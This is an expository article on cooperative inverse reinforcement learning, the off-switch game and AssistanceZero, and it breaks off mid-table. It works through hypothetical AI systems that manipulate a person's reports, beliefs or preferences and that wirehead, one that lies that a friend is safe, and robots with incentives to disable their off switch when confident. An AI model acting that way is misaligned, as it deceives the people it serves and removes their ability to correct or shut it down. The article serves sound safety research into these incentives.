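# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of fixed human preferences

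## Learning a person's preferences, and why a learner might manipulate its teacher

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called the *assistance game*, is a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person without starting from a full statement of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, and the robot has to work that out from the human's behaviour. CIRL belongs to value learning, the study of how a machine could take its objective from people instead of from a formula that a programmer fixed in advance.

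In the 2016 game, the human's preferences stay the same once play begins, whatever the robot does, so the robot seems to have nothing to gain from manipulating the human. Later researchers have tested how well that conclusion holds when the game's assumptions don't. The game addresses an older problem that value learning researchers had been describing since about 2011.

### The terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person. A *reward function* assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, a designer might give a robot vacuum cleaner one point for every gram of dust it picks up. Theorists often use the term *utility function* when the score covers a whole history or a whole world at once, but the difference doesn't matter here.

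A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard description of a planning problem. It lists the possible situations, called states, and the available actions, and gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. It also has a reward function and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, a vacuum cleaner faces an MDP if it has a correct map of which rooms are dirty and picks one room to clean each hour while children drop crumbs in the others. Solving an MDP means finding a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

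In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only clues about the state. For example, if the bedroom door is shut, the vacuum cleaner has to estimate how much dirt is behind it from the number of days since it last got in. The owner's preferences can also be a hidden part of the state.

An agent in that position works with probabilities. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its *posterior* is the set it holds after an observation. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If a kitchen robot starts at even odds on whether its owner prefers coffee or tea, and then sees her make coffee, it should raise its probability that she prefers coffee.

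How far the robot should shift its beliefs depends on how reliably people choose what they like. A *noisily rational* human usually takes the better option and makes serious mistakes less often than small ones. The owner may make tea by mistake when she slightly prefers coffee, but she will hardly ever stir in salt. The usual formula makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value. If coffee is worth one point more to her than tea, she makes coffee about 73% of the time; if it is worth three points more, about 95%. So a robot that starts out thinking "coffee by one point" and "tea by one point" are equally likely will put 73% on coffee after seeing her make one cup of it, and 88% after two.

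*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) applies this to whole reward functions. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, while IRL looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour, as when a robot watches its owner's mornings and infers that she values coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their definition from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They caution that many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and that the robot should not adopt the reward it infers as its own, which would make it want coffee for itself. Its objective should always be to get the owner what she values, and only its estimate of what that is should change.

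### Why not write the objective down

The vacuum cleaner that earns one point per gram of dust already has a bad objective, because its best policy is to empty its bag on the carpet and clean up the same dust forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a version of this example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, along with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Real systems behave similarly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a boat-racing program with a slightly wrong reward function that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of trying to win the race.

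*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that such mistakes can be patched as they turn up. An optimiser whose objective leaves out something people care about will often push the missing quantity to an extreme, because nothing in the objective holds it back. Soares's example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a machine that acts to produce as many of them as possible. Soares expects such a machine to make vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. If the designers insist on real humans, it can drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate brains directly, because each rule blocks one method without changing the objective.

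The alternative to writing an objective by hand is to learn it from examples. Soares points out that nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, yet a program can learn to recognise them. Hibbard (2012) makes the same case in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* using translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language beat programs built on linguists' rules. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learned acrobatic helicopter flight by observing a human pilot and ended up flying better than the pilot.

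However, a learned reward function is only as good as its data, and a machine trained only before it starts work will eventually meet situations the data didn't cover. Everitt and colleagues therefore see an advantage in continuing the training on the job. This is sensible, but it creates a problem, because a machine that learns while it acts can use its actions to influence what it learns.

### When the answer becomes a target

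Suppose the owner gives the kitchen a mark out of ten each evening, and the designer programs the robot to earn the highest marks it can. The robot can raise the marks by cleaning, but also by asking for them just after a guest has praised the room or while the owner is hurrying out. The designer meant the mark as evidence about the kitchen, but the robot maximises the mark itself.

Early work on value learning repeatedly ran into this problem. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that reinforcement learners maximise reward rather than what people want. He proposed instead an agent that assigns a probability to each of a pool of candidate utility functions. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign if that future came about. But those probabilities depend on what the agent will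 have seen by then, which depends partly on its own actions.

In September 2012 Hibbard withdrew his own proposal. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify the people so that they became easier to satisfy. (Soares cites this note as an admission of the animatronics flaw. Hibbard in fact rejects a similar complaint, about tiny smiling faces, and owns up to a different error.)

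The clearest worked example is a puzzle named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. It appeared in a forum post, *Cake, or death!*, online by the end of October 2012, and again in a paper by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An agent assigns 50% probability to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which utility function is right, and it accepts the answer as certain.

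In the first version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one, worth 0.5 to it now, and half the time it hears "death" and causes three, worth 1.5 now. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this the naïve form of the problem. In general, such an agent resists any change to its values. In a similar case from Soares, a system rates the animatronic dolls highly and predicts that more training data would lower their rating, so it gains by deleting its own learning machinery.

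The fix is to score each outcome by the values the agent would hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

But the agent may be able to predict that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain that cake is right and make one cake, which it values at 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay at 50–50 and cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5, so it avoids the programmer. If it could instead make three cakes or cause only one death, Armstrong's agent would be eager to hear "cake" from somebody and would give something up to arrange it. The defect is that the agent's probabilities change when it hears an answer but not when it merely predicts the same answer, so it can choose its values by choosing what to hear.

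Ordinary beliefs about facts do not work like this. A robot that gives a 70% chance to there being milk in the fridge will be at 100% or at 0% after looking, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes to 70%. It cannot expect to push its own estimate in a chosen direction by looking. Armstrong asks for the same property in values: for every action a and every candidate utility function u, the agent's expected future probability that u is correct must equal its probability now,

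E[P(u is correct) | a] = P(u is correct).

Armstrong shows that even this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one item or one of the other, and will learn which is the easy one before it has to act. Its expected score is 1.5. Now suppose it expects a reliable source to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Hearing this would lower its expected score to 1, so it avoids the source, even though its average probabilities remain 50–50 throughout and the equation holds. To prevent this, the equality must also hold given any further fact, such as "cake is easy". Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and he suspects that it may be too strict to be useful. (The later theory of *riggable* learning processes grew out of the same concern.) He instead adds compensating terms to the agent's utility function, so that it gains nothing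 by blocking or hastening a change in its values. Such an agent will also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced his paper on 29 January 2015. By then, more than a year before the assistance game, the worry had been stated independently several times, though not all of the statements describe the same act.

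### Reports, beliefs and preferences

A robot could get a better rating for cleaning its owner's kitchen, without cleaning it better, by changing any of three things about the owner, and each would need a different remedy.

A robot learning a person's preferences can change what she says about them. For example, she may think the kitchen is dirty but mumble that it is fine because the robot asks at midnight. Armstrong lists several ways to do this, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, using ambiguous words and asking leading questions. His subtlest case uses the trolley problem, a pair of moral dilemmas in which one may either pull a lever to divert a train on to a single person or push someone in front of it. The dilemmas are formally very similar, but people answer them differently, so an agent that has to generalise from simple examples could choose the one that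 leads to the generalisation it scores best on. The most extreme methods are bribes, threats and taking over the communication channel. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post of June 2014, adds a method in which the system changes the order in which it processes its own evidence, without influencing the human.

One defence against altered reports depends on the robot having an accurate model of how its owner answers at midnight. Such a robot would learn almost nothing from a midnight "fine", so it would gain nothing by waiting for one. Everitt and colleagues also cite research in which cross-checking several sources sharply reduced the incentive to corrupt a learned reward.

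The robot can change what she believes. If it sweeps the crumbs under the fridge, she sees a spotless room and sincerely gives it a ten. Soares gives a grimmer example, in which a person asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, uses the resources it saved to improve the person's life, and reports that the friend is safe. Judged by what the person sees, this is better than actually hiding the friend, but almost nobody would choose it knowing the facts. Soares concludes that a person's preferences concern the world, and that a method which ties them to observations alone will miss this. Scoring the robot on the actual state of the kitchen removes the gain from hiding crumbs, provided the robot can still learn what she wants when she doesn't see that state.

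The robot can also change what she wants. Over some months it lets standards slip a little at a time, until she does not mind a greasy hob. Her rating of ten is now sincere and well informed, so neither of the earlier defences helps. Hibbard admitted to this error, and Soares describes it too. Where a machine's ratings depend on its model of the operator, manipulating the operator into having preferences that are easier to satisfy can rate highly. Soares adds that forbidding the machine to affect the operator would not solve this, because every question it asks affects her somehow. He gives the example of a machine that searches for persuasive moral arguments and asks a person to label each one valid or invalid. If an invalid argument is persuasive enough, hearing it makes the person's label unreliable.

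Hibbard's proposed solution was to have the agent judge every future by the values people held when it began to act. He also fixed the list of people whose values count, so that the agent would not gain by creating new humans who were easier to please. Because people do change, he had the agent relearn its model of them periodically, perhaps at every step. But if the agent plans for these updates while still scoring the future by today's values, it is in the same position as the naïve agent in the cake-or-death problem. It then gains by keeping people's values from changing.

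A commenter under *Cake, or death!* suggested defining a "world" to include what would happen under each action the agent might take. The programmer's answer is then part of the world whether or not anyone asks for it, and an agent that has predicted "cake" has already learned that cake is right. The agent gains nothing by avoiding the question, and the puzzle seems to disappear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human's objective in much the same way. In their 2016 game, a *reward parameter*, written θ, fixes how much the human values each outcome. It is drawn at random before the first move, the human sees it, and it never changes. The robot's actions can change how much it knows about θ, but not θ itself. The game appears to settle whether a person's objective can really be a fact of this kind, which the learner cannot change.

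## The 2016 assistance game, worked through with paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game by listing its parts. The table shows each part and its value in their example, in which the human needs office supplies and the robot doesn't know whether she prefers paperclips or staples.

| Part | Meaning | In the office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world, which both players see | how many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
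| Aᴴ | the human's actions | make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | new items join the stock and the next round begins |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | the reward for each state, pair of actions and θ | θ for each paperclip plus 1 − θ for each staple |
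| P₀ | the probability of each starting state and θ | no supplies yet, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

Play starts with one random draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and θ. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. In each round, the players look at the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both receive the reward and see what the other did. T then determines the next state but doesn't change θ.

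Both players know P₀, so the human knows how uncertain the robot is about θ. The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that it tries to maximise that reward. Its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so it can't use those rewards to work out θ.

In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, but they treated the human as part of the robot's environment. In the assistance game, the human also plans. Her reward depends on what the robot does with what it has learned, so she has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the reward has no term for either.

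### Why the robot needs only its belief

Games in which teammates know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single agent. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if your θ is below a half, otherwise make paperclips". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from what she makes. Any pair of policies for the two players corresponds to a plan for the coordinator. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ|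 hidden states.

An agent in a POMDP can always act optimally using only its current probabilities. The coordinator has the same probabilities as the robot, since neither has any private information. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and its posterior over θ.

This result is the best two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid calling it a solution to the game, because a real person and a real robot might not settle on the same plan. They leave for future work how the two would agree on one.

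### One round of teaching

In the office-supplies example, the human acts in the first round, the robot acts alone in the second, and the game ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase an apprenticeship game.

The robot will get no more information, so it should make whatever has the highest average reward under its posterior. The reward is linear in θ, so only the posterior's mean, m, matters. The expected reward is 90(1 − m) for ninety staples, 50 for fifty of each, and 90m for ninety paperclips. The robot should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and fifty of each in between. If it learns nothing from the human, m is 1/2 and it earns 50.

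If the human makes what she likes best, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes, she makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, so m is 1/4 and ninety staples are worth 67.5. The expected value is the same after two paperclips, so the robot earns 67.5 on average.

She can do better than this. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her while one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make ninety more, worth 45.9, and she would rather have fifty of each, worth 50. By making one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

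Over both rounds, she can end up with 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. Having 51 of each is worth 51 for any θ. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ), which is more than 51 only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. The paperclips are worth 92θ, which is more than 51 only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. So she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 1/2.

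The robot has no reason to change its response. After the human makes two staples, the mean of the robot's posterior is 41/184, about 0.22, so it still makes ninety staples. After the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the mean is 1/2, so the robot makes fifty of each. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the thresholds, and the robot's average output follows from them. With probability 41/92 the human makes staples, and the robot's ninety staples are then worth 90 × 143/184, or about 69.9. Paperclips have the same probability and the same value. With probability 10/92 she makes one of each, and the robot's output is worth 50. The average is

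(82/92) × 69.9 + (10/92) × 50 ≈ 67.8.

That is only 0.3 more than the robot earns from an expert demonstration, so most of the benefit comes from watching the human at all. A robot that knew θ exactly would earn only about 0.0001 more. However, the human can overuse the middle signal. If she made one of each whenever θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot would earn 66.7, less than it earns from an expert demonstration.

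Designers of robots that learn from demonstrations usually assume that the person demonstrates the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a person who understands the robot has a reason to break that assumption. They expect experienced users to do this, and they warn that wrong assumptions about users are a well-known source of software bugs.

They tested the size of the effect in a simulated navigation task. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run. The robot inferred the reward from the route and then drove itself for the second half. The simulated human took the route with the highest reward in one condition, and in the other took a route that balanced reward against how much it would teach the robot. Both conditions used the same 500 randomly chosen reward parameters, and the reward had either 3 or 10 features.

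Regret is the reward that the robot lost by not knowing θ. With 3 features, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching demonstrations. With 10 features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the gap as especially large with 10 features, but it was only slightly larger (11.8 against 11.1), and teaching removed a smaller share of the regret. An expert tends to go straight to the best spot and stay there, which gives the robot little information about the rest of the grid. The experiment shows that teaching helps this kind of robot, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that people would teach this way.

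### Why forcing the human's hand does not pay

A simple way to add manipulation to the game is to give the robot a lever in the first round that forces the human to make two paperclips, whatever she wants. The paper's version has no such lever.

If the robot pulls the lever, she makes paperclips at every value of θ, so seeing her make them gives the robot no evidence about θ. The posterior is the same as the prior, and the robot can do no better than make fifty of each and earn 50. If it had left her alone, it would have earned 67.8.

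A robot would behave differently if it mistook the forced paperclips for a free choice. It would conclude that θ is above 51/92 and expect to earn 69.9 from ninety paperclips. This is more than the 67.8 it would expect from letting the human choose, because a free human sometimes signals that she has no strong preference. So it would pull the lever. But θ is still as likely to be low as high, so the ninety paperclips are worth 45 on average, less than the robot would have earned by ignoring her.

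The reason that a correct robot leaves the lever alone doesn't depend on paperclips. For any action a that the robot might take, consider every observation o that could follow, and average the resulting posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its observation:

Σₒ P(o | a) P(θ | o, a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ).

The first equality is a rule of probability. The second holds because θ was drawn before the robot acted, and the robot acted without knowing it. In the example, if the human chooses freely, the posterior mean is 0.22 with probability 41/92, 0.5 with probability 10/92 and 0.78 with probability 41/92, which averages to 0.5. If the robot pulls the lever, the mean is 0.5 every time. The average is the same in both cases, so the robot can't expect to push its own estimate towards paperclips.

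The robot's action does affect how widely the estimates spread around that average. The robot's best score is the largest of 90(1 − m), 50 and 90m, which is lowest when m is near a half and rises towards either end. The robot therefore scores higher on average when the estimates are more spread out, and interfering with the human's signals can only bring them closer together.

Armstrong set this condition for value learners. A robot in the assistance game meets both this condition and his stronger version as long as its probabilities are correct, because the same calculation works after the robot has learned something else about the world.

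Even inside the game, the robot loses by interfering only while the human's behaviour still carries information that it could use. If it is certain that θ is 0.9, it expects a reward of 81 from ninety paperclips whether or not it lets her choose, so using the lever does not reduce that reward. The same problem arises in the off-switch game, a later model in which the human can turn the robot off.

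### Who drew the conclusion

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claim that the game protects people from manipulation, and their main text does not discuss manipulation. They say the game can be used to analyse both players' incentives, and they end by calling for machines that provably converge to the right purpose.

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, made the stronger claim in talks. It concerned *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes the mechanism that delivers its reward instead of doing the task. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) argued that a reward signal gives the robot information about the reward and is not the reward itself, which avoids wireheading. In conference slides from the same month, Russell (2017) described the reward signal as a human action, on the grounds that "[h]ijacking the mechanism loses information". This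 generalizes the lever argument. Russell's (2019) slides presented the basic game alongside a theorem that a robot in the off-switch model is "provably beneficial".

Like the assistance game, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats reward as evidence. It proposes an agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function. Everitt and Hutter found that they could remove the incentive to wirehead by restricting the agent's actions, with a constraint stated in terms of the agent's own beliefs. The need for this constraint suggests that treating reward as evidence is not enough, and that the agent's beliefs about the evidence also have to be right.

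Other writers repeated the conclusion with varying care. The 2017 forum post *CIRL Wireheading* reports that some people had argued that the assistance game should avoid wireheading, and gives a counterexample in which the robot misreads what the human does. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contrasts Russell's principles for beneficial machines with social media algorithms that pursue clicks and learn to make their users more predictable. Class slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, state the conclusion most bluntly, saying that in CIRL the robot is "worse off if it modifies the human". This goes too far because the game has no action that changes what the human wants, so it can't show that such an action would be bad for the robot.

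### What the argument needs

The lever argument depends on four assumptions, and the office-supplies numbers show what happens without each of them.

θ must stay fixed. Suppose the robot could turn the human into someone who cares only about paperclips, and the game then scored it by her new preferences. θ would become 1, and ninety paperclips would be worth 90, which is far more than the 67.8 that it can earn by learning what she wants. The equation for the average posterior would no longer help, because it assumes that the robot's action can't affect θ.

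The robot's prior must be correct. If it starts out certain that θ is at least 0.6, ninety paperclips are the best choice at every value it considers possible. Nothing the human does could change its choice, so it would expect to lose nothing by pulling the lever. If θ is really 0.1, it delivers paperclips worth 9 when it could have delivered staples worth 81.

The robot's model of the human must also be correct. The robot that thought the human had freely chosen paperclips, when the choice was forced, had the right prior and applied Bayes' rule correctly. It pulled the lever expecting 69.9 and got 45 only because it was wrong about how the human's actions come about.

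Finally, the human must know θ. In the game she sees it before her first move, but a real office worker may not know whether her department will need paperclips next month. If she guesses wrong, she passes the mistake on to the robot. A robot whose model of her allowed for such mistakes would learn from her more slowly, and it still couldn't learn what she doesn't know by watching her.

Some of these assumptions are more demanding than others. Designers can, in principle, widen a prior or improve a human model by collecting more data, but they can't make a person's preferences immune to influence, because that assumption is about people rather than the robot.

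### From two recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

For some time researchers could solve only tiny versions of the game because the coordinator has so many options. Each round it must pick an action for the robot and a rule that specifies one human action for every possible θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. With three robot actions as well, the coordinator has 177,147 options in every round.

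Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. A POMDP planner works backwards from the last round, so when it evaluates an early move, it already has the robot's planned response to each possible human action. Because the human knows θ, the planner can calculate how good each of her actions would be for each θ and keep only the best one. It then has to choose only among the robot's actions, and the plan it finds is still optimal.

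The test was a cooking game in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't say which. She and the robot each add one ingredient at a time or wait. Both earn 1 if they finish the right dish and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved every case up to six recipes in less than half a second. An approximate version of the new method handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

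The human did more teaching in the larger games. In one, she adds tomatoes at once if she wants soup, because only soup needs them. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, because any ingredient she could usefully add would also fit the soup. Waiting wastes a turn, but it lets the robot work out that she doesn't want soup, since she would have added tomatoes if she did. A robot that used standard inverse reinforcement learning, paired with a human who ignored it, got the recipe wrong up to half the time, while the pair that solved the game together always got it right.

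Malik and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Their method needs only the probability of each human action, given how good the actions are for her in light of what the robot will do next. It therefore also works for a noisily rational human. In a test with four recipes, some robots had planned for a rational human and others for a noisily rational one, and each then worked with both kinds. Averaged over the robots' assumptions, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she made mistakes. When she didn't teach, the success rate was about 70% with a rational human and 40% with an error-prone one. So teaching made up for a good deal of error in these small games. A pilot study gave some sign that real people teach in this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

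The biggest increase in scale came seven years later. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan from the 2016 paper, presents an assistance game based on the video game Minecraft. A human has a blueprint of a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant who can't see the blueprint helps build the house. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, both earn a point, and each incorrect action loses them a point. The blueprint is θ, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

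Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. The shared reward thus helps prevent interference. In the paperclip example, too, the robot has no incentive to compete with the human, because her two items count as much for it as for her.

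AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by planning ahead. AlphaZero plans with known rules and scoring, but an assistant has to predict what the human will do next and which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to make both predictions and uses them to plan. Its estimate of θ is a set of probabilities for which block belongs in each position. The network learns to estimate these from simulated games instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, so the robot's posterior is approximate.

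The simulated games need a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight human models. Two were trained to build houses as well as possible, one of them an approximation of the noisily rational human. Both predicted real people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. After ten minutes, the best of these had finished 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. The model they chose combines imitation with planning, and it finished 75% and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation did.

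In 1,000 test games with this simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert helper, in the way that companies train chatbots on example answers, built about 3% and saved almost no work. Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, who each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed other wrong ones.

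The study is good evidence that the game can now be solved at a useful size, with a human model learned from data. It is not evidence about manipulation, because Laidlaw and colleagues kept the assumptions that rule it out. The blueprint stays the same throughout a game, whatever the assistant does. The participants could see the blueprint overlaid on the building site, so they knew their goal. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the prior was close to correct. Only the human model was allowed to be imperfect, and the result there is encouraging, since an assistant trained on a simulated human built from five people's data also helped 16 others.

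The researchers also simplified the human's side of the game by fixing her policy first and then training the assistant to respond to it. As a result, the two never worked out a joint plan as they do in the 2016 equilibrium. The simulated human doesn't infer what the assistant believes or choose her actions to correct those beliefs, so she can teach only in the ways that the five recorded people did.

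Laidlaw and colleagues state that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. This is correct during training, since the researchers chose the blueprint and can check every block against it. They suggest training chatbots in the same way. Developers would write task descriptions, one language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. Here they claim only that there would be "less incentive" to deceive, which is appropriate because the judge's verdict would stand in for θ, and an assistant that learned to mislead the judge would be rewarded for it.

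## The off-switch game, and whether the robot still defers once it has learned enough

In the office-supplies example, the human never gives the robot an order it could disobey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, posted in November 2016 and published in 2017) adds a simple order to shut down. The human can switch the robot off, unless the robot disables the switch first.

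At the time, people disagreed about whether a machine would resist shutdown only if a programmer gave it an instinct for survival. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the argument into a game to find out when it holds.

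### One proposal and one switch

The robot is considering a single action, such as ordering a pallet of paperclips. The order is worth U to the human, and U can be positive or negative. She knows U, but she can't write her preferences down well enough to hand them over, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. As with θ in the earlier game, U is fixed before the robot moves and the robot can't change it. The robot can do one of three things:

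- place the order without consulting her, for instance by disabling the switch, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- announce the order and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead, which earns U, or presses the switch, which earns 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an order worth U go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

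Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, it places the order when E[U] is above zero and switches itself off when E[U] is below zero.

The game leaves out a lot. It has one decision and one human, and both players know the same facts about everything except U. (Garber and colleagues later defined a version in which each player sees things the other doesn't, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes as the most general form of the game.)

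### Why an uncertain robot waits

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a perfectly rational human, who lets the order go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting then earns max(U, 0), which is never less than the U earned by placing the order or the 0 earned by switching off. The same holds on average, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive, because waiting avoids the bad cases that come with placing the order and keeps the good ones that switching off would lose.

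Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning underlies a standard theorem about the value of information, by which free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive, and that is all the robot needs to know.

How much the robot gains depends on how unsure it is. Suppose that its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a rational human, waiting is worth

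E[max(U, 0)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this comes to 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. Placing the order at once is worth 1. The robot expects her to press the switch about 31% of the time, and it gains 0.40 by letting her. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects her to press only about 2% of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.004. That robot still waits, but the gain is very small. As the standard deviation falls towards zero, so does Δ.

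The result depends on the human's decision being connected to U. If lightning knocked the robot out 30% of the time, whatever U was, waiting for the lightning would be worth 0.7 × E[U]. Placing the order would be worth more whenever E[U] is positive, so the robot would do better to protect itself from the lightning. In 2015, Soares and three co-authors had tried to get a machine to accept shutdown by adjusting its utility function, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in their game, if the human chose at random, regardless of U, waiting would never be better than both of the robot's other options. At most it would tie with one of them, for example with placing the order if she were certain to allow it.

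### When the human makes mistakes

Under Corollary 1, a robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never makes a mistake. If the robot is sure that the order is worth 1, the value of waiting equals the probability that the human lets the order through. If she wrongly presses the switch one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 0.99, so the robot places the order. If she never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 1, the same as placing the order.

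The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler knows little about driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the same reasoning would lead any robot to ignore a human if the robot is confident enough and doubts the human enough, whether or not its confidence is justified.

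Most people fall somewhere between a toddler and a perfectly rational human. The paper models them as noisily rational, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices become closer to random. The coffee drinker earlier had a β of 1. The table gives the value of each choice to a robot whose belief about U has a mean of 1.

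| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Placing the order | Waiting for a perfectly rational human | Waiting for a noisily rational human (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.21 |
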